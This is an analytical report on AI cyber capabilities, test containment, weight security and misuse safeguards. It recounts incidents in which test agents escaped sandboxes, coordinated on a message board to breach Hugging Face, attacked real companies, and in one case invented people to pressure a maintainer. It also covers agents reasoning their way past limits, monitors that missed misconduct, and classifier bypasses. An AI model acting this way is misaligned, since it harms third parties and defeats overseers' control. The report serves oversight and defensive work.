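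### Was Mythos Preview exceptional?

Within days of Anthropic's April announcement, the security firm AISLE challenged the idea that finding such flaws required a restricted model. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the firm's founder, Fort, gave eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, the faulty function from FreeBSD. All eight spotted the flaw. Only one fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and the prompt had hinted at the kind of error to consider.

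Fort acknowledged that giving models the vulnerable function skips the work of finding it. A model that calls everything vulnerable will also pass any test that contains only vulnerable code. After a reader noticed that one of the models still reported the flaw in FreeBSD's repaired code, Fort ran that code through six models three times each. Only one model was right every time, and three were wrong every time.

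Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a slightly more realistic test in *Needles and haystacks*. It gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whole files and a simple request to find the vulnerability. None found either of the two flaws, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a penetration tester's review of the dispute. Most still failed when Semgrep told them which function to examine.

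AISLE answered with a scanner that uses cheap models to describe each file, search it for flaws and then repeatedly question the findings. Fort reports in *System Over Model* that one small open-weight model found the FreeBSD flaw in the full file in all three attempts, and correctly did not flag the repaired version. Semgrep's stronger models had failed on that file, so the prompts and repeated checking probably explain the difference. AISLE also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and it returned hundreds of candidates. People and coding assistants reviewed the best 30 to 40, and some were real flaws that nobody had reported.

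Cheap models can search a whole codebase, but someone has to sort the results. Even if a scanner wrongly flagged only one file in a hundred, a scan of 35,000 files would produce 350 false reports. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. The scanner found the FreeBSD flaw on a second run, among many false positives.

Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. But Anthropic filters reports before people see them, and Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that without knowing the false-alarm rate in the unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical.

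AI scans of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, produced weaker results. A Mythos scan in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one, of low severity. Curl's lead developer concluded that the hype around the model was mainly marketing, but also considers AI tools far better than older code scanners (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). In November, an Anthropic scanning service using a model it did not name reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The service was good at finding bugs but poor at judging whether they affected security. The team confirmed five of the vulnerabilities and found that another 36 were real bugs with no security significance by its standards, which it had recently tightened (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

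But new flaws are unusually hard to find in curl, because other AI tools had already prompted between two and three hundred fixes. By contrast, the penetration tester's review attributes 271 of Firefox's 423 security fixes in April to Mythos. Results also vary by type of flaw. For one common web flaw, which lets users reach other people's data, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks Mythos 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found, although Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the rest.

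Nearly everyone in this dispute, including Anthropic, has a commercial interest in it. The sceptics have the better case on finding flaws. Mythos Preview was probably better than other models at searching unaided, but its lead was modest enough that a well-built system around a cheaper model could make up much of it. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that AISI also rated GPT-5.5, which is generally available, as comparable at finding vulnerabilities.

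Anthropic's claim about exploits holds up much better. AISLE asked its models to explain how an attack might work but did not have them build one. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, depending on the version of the test, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Semgrep's *Mythos* also names exploit writing as the model's main advance, though it is otherwise scornful of the hype and of many rebuttals to it. Mythos Preview held that lead in the spring of 2026, but Astra had passed it by September.

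### From the model's ability to human uplift

All of these tests measure what a model does by itself, while several thresholds concern uplift. Measuring uplift takes a controlled study, in which researchers randomly assign some participants to use the model and others to use only existing tools, then give both groups the same targets and amount of time.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. This evidence is anecdotal, with no comparison group and no count of similar requests that failed. Engineers at an AI company also know how to get good work out of a model.

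This gap in the evidence may not matter much for unskilled attackers. If a model can turn a one-paragraph request into a working exploit, its success rate when working alone is a fair estimate of what a beginner could achieve with it, provided the beginner can pay for the computing and get past the safeguards. But the trials probably understate what a skilled team could do with Astra, because OpenAI wanted to test autonomy and barred its specialists from helping.

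## Keeping test models contained

In a cyber test, a developer tells a model to attack something, gives it the tools, and switches off the classifiers that would stop a customer from doing the same. If the test computers have any route to real systems, little protects those systems except the model's own training. The tests also favour persistence and inventive ways around obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Even rare behaviour will turn up in that many runs.

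### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in began in July 2026, while OpenAI was running the exploit-writing test ExploitGym on several models. An unreleased research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and teamwork, did most of what followed, and Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work through a task with tools). Each was supposed to work alone, without a direct internet connection. But the agents could install software through an internal service that fetched it from outside, and that service had unknown flaws. The agents used the service first to leave messages for each other and then to get out of the test environment.

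Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, roughly 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents began with 14 users' access keys that were already exposed online. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data.

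The attack gained the agents nothing. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Most of the agents had already worked out the secret text they needed to submit, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version made no such check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead, while a few others refused to take part.

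OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the software service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents found another flaw and used it to regain internet access.

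Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several warning signs. The company closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. When it published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. Commercial models had been no help with the attack logs because their safeguards did not distinguish between investigators and attackers, so the company used an open-weight model.

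OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's response started with an alert on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion at Hugging Face, about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them, which it had already replaced. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and told the public on 21 July.

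OpenAI had relied too heavily on one boundary, and a shared service crossed it. The company already monitored models' written reasoning in much of its training and internal coding work, but not in these tests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but an incident is easier to catch after studying it. A better monitor would also not have fixed the decision of 27 June, when people received an alert and let the run continue.

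The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and focused on 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation process, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and identified three incidents the day after. It sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the first search had missed:

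- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the same name, and took credentials and customer-facing production data in the course of four runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it realised that the company was real.
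- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

All four happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, the company that later tested Astra. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

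The UK's AISI deliberately gave the agents it was testing internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, and ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Later that day it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law News. AISI has found no resulting harm.

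Stronger containment would have helped OpenAI, but in the other cases the models had no barriers to break through. The incidents were more alike in how people set up the tests. The developers' usual safeguards were off, live monitoring was inadequate, and the instructions did not set clear limits. Many of the tasks were also broken, or impossible to complete as intended. Clear limits seem to help a lot. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

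The models' share of the blame is harder to determine. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record and altering the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

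Newer models behave better but still need containment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic published the 30% figure eight days after it released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on real systems.

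Anthropic also maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have blocked the behaviour. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nobody outside the company could check this while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record and agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. In its own later tests, Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July, but the system that checks autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked only two.

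### Delays and new controls

OpenAI's two-week pause covered some reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks), including part of Astra's. Smaller runs then continued under stricter controls. The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the longer delay did not directly hold up the model released on 3 September. OpenAI was also delaying work on Astra because of its possible Critical rating, so it is difficult to say how much the incident itself delayed Astra.

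OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. This part of its research systems no longer includes the software service that the agents exploited. OpenAI also monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. When responders receive an alert of the highest severity, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the staff who received the June alert would have had to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false.

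Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its new live classifier blocks a model's attempts to escape a test before they are carried out, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much better than reading records afterwards. One of Anthropic's new after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor that relies on a model's reasoning can repeat its mistakes, so it should also check the model's actions and network traffic.

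Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation and to confirm that every challenge is solvable. Testers should also have the model try to break out beforehand, offline and under close supervision. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no internet connection. When such a claim was false, it gave Claude a reason to think that real systems were simulated. In August, OpenAI also promised to give its outside testers recommended controls.

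These conditions could make tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model tested without it may seem less capable than it is. AISI now plans finer network controls and will require testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This seems a reasonable compromise because most tests need only a few tools that testers can supply in advance.

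### The 56% and zero result

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the July behaviour. It placed the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and added decoys, which were off-limits systems that a model might attack instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried, and this was not simply because it gave up, since it still solved some of the tasks properly.

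The difference is large enough to suggest a real improvement, but it does not justify weaker containment. If a model made no attempts in 100 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even a rate of one in a thousand would produce dozens of attempts in an experiment like July's, which had tens of thousands of agents. The comparison is also with Sol, but the unreleased research model did most of the damage in July.

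OpenAI designed the test around an incident it had already studied, and was training its models against the same kinds of behaviour, so Astra may do worse in an unfamiliar situation. The message board also mattered. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the agents active on it at the height of the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI's description of the decoy test mentions no such pressure from other agents. OpenAI says the figures describe only behaviour under the test conditions, without cyber safeguards.

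### Judging a test plan

A plan for testing a model's cyber abilities should satisfy a reviewer on six points:

- Isolation: At least two independent barriers separate the model from real systems, and the testers have tried to break each one. They treat every shared service the model can reach as part of the boundary.
- Credentials: Nothing inside the test environment unlocks anything outside it. Separate runs do not share passwords or access keys, as OpenAI's agents did, and the keys for calling the model stay outside.
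- Network access: The connection is off by default, and someone checks this before each evaluation. If a test needs the internet, the plan gives the reason, lists the permitted destinations, and tells the model what is off limits.
- Live monitoring: A system that knows the limits of the exercise checks reasoning, actions and traffic during the run, and can block an action before it takes effect.
- Authority to stop: A named person on duty can halt every related run without seeking approval. The plan sets a deadline for doing so when an alert remains unexplained, and names who may approve a restart.
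- Notice to third parties: The plan states who will contact affected organisations, the makers of any flawed software and the authorities, and how soon. Testers keep records that let a victim match the activity to its own logs, and send a first warning before they have the full explanation.

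## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. Running a model is far cheaper than training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and an estimate of under half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (pieces of words). Those figures are old, and a current frontier model needs expensive hardware, but a criminal group can rent it by the hour.

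Attackers can also get at a model's abilities without the weights. They can use a stolen account, train another model on its answers (distillation), or learn how the developer built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of this know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

| Target | What the attacker gets | Can the developer cut it off? | Defences that help |
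|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, without the developer's outer safeguards | No | Encryption, few people with access, limits on outgoing data |
| An account | Use of the model, with whatever safeguards apply to that account | Yes, once it notices | Strong log-in checks, separate permission for each model, monitoring for unusual use |
| Answers, for distillation | A model that imitates some of the original's abilities | Only further collection | Identity checks, limits on queries, detection of accounts that work together |
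| Know-how | Methods for building a similar model | No | Sharing only with staff who need it, searches for hidden devices |

These defences don't substitute for one another. Encrypting the weights doesn't protect against distillation, because the attacker queries the model like any other customer, and query limits don't stop an employee who can copy the files.

### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field use the security scale from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop, and includes the controls of the levels below it.

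| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access logs; a second proof of identity at log-in |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A narrow software interface to the weights; approval by more than one person; searches for hidden devices |
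| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a fully isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND offered the controls as rough minimums. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed sharply about the last two. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best efforts. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The first edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres, though meeting them would take much more work.

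### What developers say they have

Outsiders can't place the leading developers on RAND's scale with much confidence. When OpenAI released Astra, it listed stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. But none of its three notices about Astra gives a RAND level or names an outside body that checked the protections against theft. Google DeepMind recommends a security level at its cyber threshold that roughly matches SL3, but outsiders can't tell from a recommendation which protections are in place. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard that aimed to stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. The standard therefore fell short of SL3 on insiders.

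In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that model weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though this will probably become rarer. A developer that allows this does not even meet SL2.

Companies have good reason to keep some details of their defences secret, since a full description would help attackers. But an independent auditor could examine the controls and publish only the level reached and the date. Without something like this, a reader learns from a claim of "enhanced" protection that security has improved, but not which attackers it would stop.

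### The main controls and their costs

Giving fewer people access to the weights reduces the number of potential thieves and of accounts that a thief could take over. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers without access may have to wait for a colleague who has it before they can examine or change a model. RAND's compromise is a restricted interface that lets researchers run and modify the model but not easily copy it.

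Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted transfer useless to anyone without the keys. It protects less while the model is running, because ordinary computers need the weights in readable form. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside protected hardware. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Confidential computing also makes faults harder to diagnose, because engineers can no longer freely inspect a running system.

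Model weights are large, so limiting the rate at which data can leave a server slows their theft. Copying a two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second but about 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team time to notice. Ordinary responses are much smaller than the weights, so a server could still answer customers under a fairly strict limit. Anthropic announced early controls of this kind in May 2025.

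RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how much data can leave a network. Some considered them extremely useful and inexpensive, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Each view seems reasonable for a different part of a company. A server that only answers customers rarely needs to send out terabytes, but a research cluster moves checkpoints and data constantly. A limit on one route also achieves little if a thief can split the files across several.

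Requiring two people to approve access prevents a single dishonest employee or stolen account from getting at the weights. It also causes delays, especially when something breaks at night. People who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them, so the requirement works best for rare actions such as making a new copy of the weights.

Measures to reduce insider risk include background checks, monitoring of how staff handle the weights and, at SL4, occasional tests of employees' integrity. These measures can damage trust and make it harder to recruit people who value open research. RAND found that the most disputed measures at the highest security levels were those that greatly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

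The same checks should cover AI agents, which can gain privileges that would worry a company if a new employee had them. OpenAI's agents gained such privileges in July. Many of them also cooperated with each other, so a second approval adds little protection if it comes from another copy of the model that made the request.

### What attackers took in recent incidents

A small group in a private Discord chat began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced it in April 2026. According to Bloomberg's account, relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that access to guess the model's online location, helped by information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Two weeks later, the group reportedly still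 had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that a spokesperson described the breach as contained within the contractor's environment. None of these accounts suggests that the group copied the weights. The group used the model on computers it did not control, which is a serious failure of access control, but a developer can cut off that access. The contractor's account should not have been able to open Mythos Preview unless someone had specifically granted it permission.

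The arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October concerned technical know-how rather than model weights. According to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where meetings often covered unpublished research and technical progress. Someone had installed it about two days earlier. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says filmed the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI fired him and had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

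Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They cite what they call considerable support from a foreign government (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). His lawyers responded that he had booked his family's flights to Saudi Arabia for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation.

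Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that the judge released him on bond in November and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The case is therefore weak evidence of foreign espionage, at least so far, and better evidence that a company can secure its weights and still leave its plans exposed to a cheap microphone.

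In 2024, the Justice Department charged a Google engineer with copying documents containing trade secrets and other confidential information from the company's network to a personal account while he was secretly affiliated with AI companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Also in October, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security researchers, which Cathedral disputes. If Anthropic's account is right,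 the separation between its office systems and its models held. But salary records and messages could help a more patient attacker decide which employee to bribe or impersonate.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without a break-in, by collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had made a vaguer accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier. Anthropic's figures average under 700 exchanges per account, which could pass for ordinary use, so a limit on each account would probably have missed much of the activity. Detecting it requires looking for patterns across accounts. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of Claude's ability the other models acquired.

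No developer has reported losing the weights of a current frontier model in any of these incidents. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a victim may never notice the theft. The attackers most able to steal weights are also the best at hiding it.

### How theft affects a release decision

Each new customer who uses the model over the internet gives thieves another account to steal. A cloud company or government that runs the model on its own machines holds another copy of the weights, and the weights are only as safe as the least secure copy.

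Suppose each site that hosts a model's weights has a 2% chance per year of having them stolen, independently of the other sites. With ten sites, the yearly chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. These figures are invented, and shared software would make the thefts less independent, but each added site still raises the risk, so a developer should approve hosting sites one at a time. It should ask each site to meet the same security level as its own data centres. If a site can't, that is a reason to offer access over the internet instead.

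The clearest known leaks happened after developers shared their models with outsiders, and did not require a break-in at the developer's data centre. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. Meta's LLaMA spread online in 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

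Sharing access to a model without sharing its weights also carries a risk of unauthorised use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 companies at first, but David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that thousands of people in those companies could probably use it. Lindner considered unauthorised access almost inevitable, and more likely with each company added. The White House came to share this worry. Lindner also argued that if a random online group could get in, China already had. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, and using the model through a contractor's account gives an intruder much less than having its weights would.

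Holding a model back reduces the number of accounts with access and the number of copies, but it does not protect the original weights. The work on Astra that OpenAI paused in August did not yet meet the company's new controls, so for some time a possibly Critical model had less protection than OpenAI thought it needed.

The possibility of an unnoticed theft is a slight reason to give defenders early access. If a hostile government already has the model, withholding it from the people who fix software only helps that government. But a developer should not rely on this argument without some evidence of a theft, since it could otherwise justify releasing any model.

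### Whether to train what nobody can secure

Some people conclude that developers should not train a model they cannot secure, because restricting who can use a model cannot undo its theft. RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and methods could not yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. A model that such a state would badly want to steal is therefore dangerous as soon as it exists. OpenAI accepts part of this argument by requiring safeguards for a Critical model even if the company never plans to release it.

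Companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, but market forces probably won't make them protect model weights well enough, as Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A company that loses its weights loses part of its lead over competitors, while the victims of the resulting attacks suffer most of the other harm. The company therefore has reason to spend less on security than the public would want.

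The usual reply is that stopping one developer does not stop the technology. OpenAI predicted in an April 2026 action plan that frontier cyber ability was unlikely to remain concentrated. If a comparable model will soon be available elsewhere, theft mainly gives attackers the ability sooner. The extra harm is then roughly the harm they could do with the stolen model each month, multiplied by the number of months they gain. A developer that waits for SL5 might also wait for years, leaving defenders without a tool for finding and repairing flaws.

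This reply is good when rivals are close behind but weak when a developer is well ahead, because theft then gives the thief the model's capabilities many months early. That lead matters more while many known flaws remain unpatched. The reply also assumes that defenders will get the model. If the developer secures the model poorly and doesn't release it, thieves could steal it while defenders get no benefit from it.

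A strict ban is also hard to apply because developers don't know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it. OpenAI's August warning about Astra, for instance, concerned a model that already existed. A more workable rule is to forecast a model's abilities, decide which attackers it would attract, and have the matching security in place before a large training run begins. If early checkpoints do better than expected, the developer pauses until its security catches up. RAND warned that some of the higher-level measures could take years to build, so a company that expects to need SL4 or SL5 has to start on them several model generations in advance.

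## Testing the safeguards against misuse

People who don't have a copy of a model's weights must use the model through its developer's systems, where safeguards check their requests. Testing can't prove that these safeguards will always hold. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. But testing can give some idea of how long an attacker would need to get past the safeguards and how much doing so would help them, neither of which the proof settles.

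### The layers a request meets

The first layer is the model's trained refusals, which developers strengthen partly by exposing the model to attacks written by other models. Refusals work best when the conversation makes the harmful purpose plain. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse most dual-use security work for accounts it considers higher risk.

Classifiers can catch harmful requests that the model was willing to answer, as well as harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a small detector, called a probe, that screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. When a conversation is blocked, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most of Anthropic's products. OpenAI has a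 similar system that can pause an answer partway through while a second check runs.

If a classifier misses only 1% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts still has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Harm can also build up across requests that each look acceptable. Developers therefore track risk by account. When an account exceeds OpenAI's risk thresholds, the company may review its activity, tighten its restrictions, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban it. Tracking accounts catches repeated attempts and suspicious patterns, but it is less useful against an intruder using a stolen account with a good record.

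Developers also search stored conversations for misuse that the live checks missed. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days for this purpose, and admits that the policy hurts its relations with customers. These searches come too late to prevent the first harm, but they can reveal a new jailbreak before many people use it.

Several layers of safeguards are much better than one only if they have different weaknesses. For biology, OpenAI trains refusals separately from the classifiers so that the same trick is less likely to defeat both.

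### Why cyber requests are hard to judge

A maintainer who wants to fix a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it can send the same request with the same code. A classifier usually can't determine from the text who is asking or whether they have permission.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block all of them.
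- High-risk dual uses include writing exploits and penetration testing. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it on Fable 5 until it has better ways to identify them.
- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic considers these requests mostly defensive but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses include fixing known flaws, installing patches and analysing logs. Anthropic doesn't intend to block these.

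Finding flaws falls into two of these categories. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find ordinary flaws but not those that other widely available models would miss. This aim is sensible but hard to apply, because the classifier has to judge how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. The range of flaws Fable 5 should find also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic applies a simpler rule to Fable 5.1, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, but Anthropic still blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software reaches users. Attackers more often have only the compiled version. The rule suits maintainers, who have their own source code, but it doesn't stop attackers from searching open-source programs, and it hinders defenders who want to check software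 they have bought.

### The safety margin and false alarms

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, letting through only those that look very clearly safe. It calls this a "safety margin". According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected the blocks to frustrate users but accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

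The margin also limits the damage from small failures. Someone who gets just past the classifier usually reaches only material that was probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and it puts the technique in the Amazon report that preceded Fable 5's recall in this category because weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

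An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms are so common. Suppose that a model receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 1,000 malicious requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

- True alarms: 99% of 1,000, or 990.
- False alarms: 1% of 9,999,000, or about 100,000.

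Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the classifier correctly identifies 99% of both harmful and harmless requests. A second check can help a lot. If it confirms 99% of the true alarms and clears 99% of the false ones, about 980 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain. It would probably do worse in practice, because both systems may misclassify the same harmless requests as attacks.

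A developer can reasonably respond to a single alarm by having a weaker model answer, but it shouldn't ban the user. The false alarms would also affect some users far more than others. If security workers sent 100,000 of the harmless requests and the classifier flagged 90% of them, their requests would account for 90,000 of the roughly 100,000 false alarms, and other customers would hardly notice the classifier. Counting alarms by account doesn't solve this, since an honest penetration tester may set off as many as a criminal. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" for dual-use work.

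### How testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote attack tasks, such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Testers generally had to get the model to complete a task, not just say something it shouldn't. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed, the likely reason would be the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

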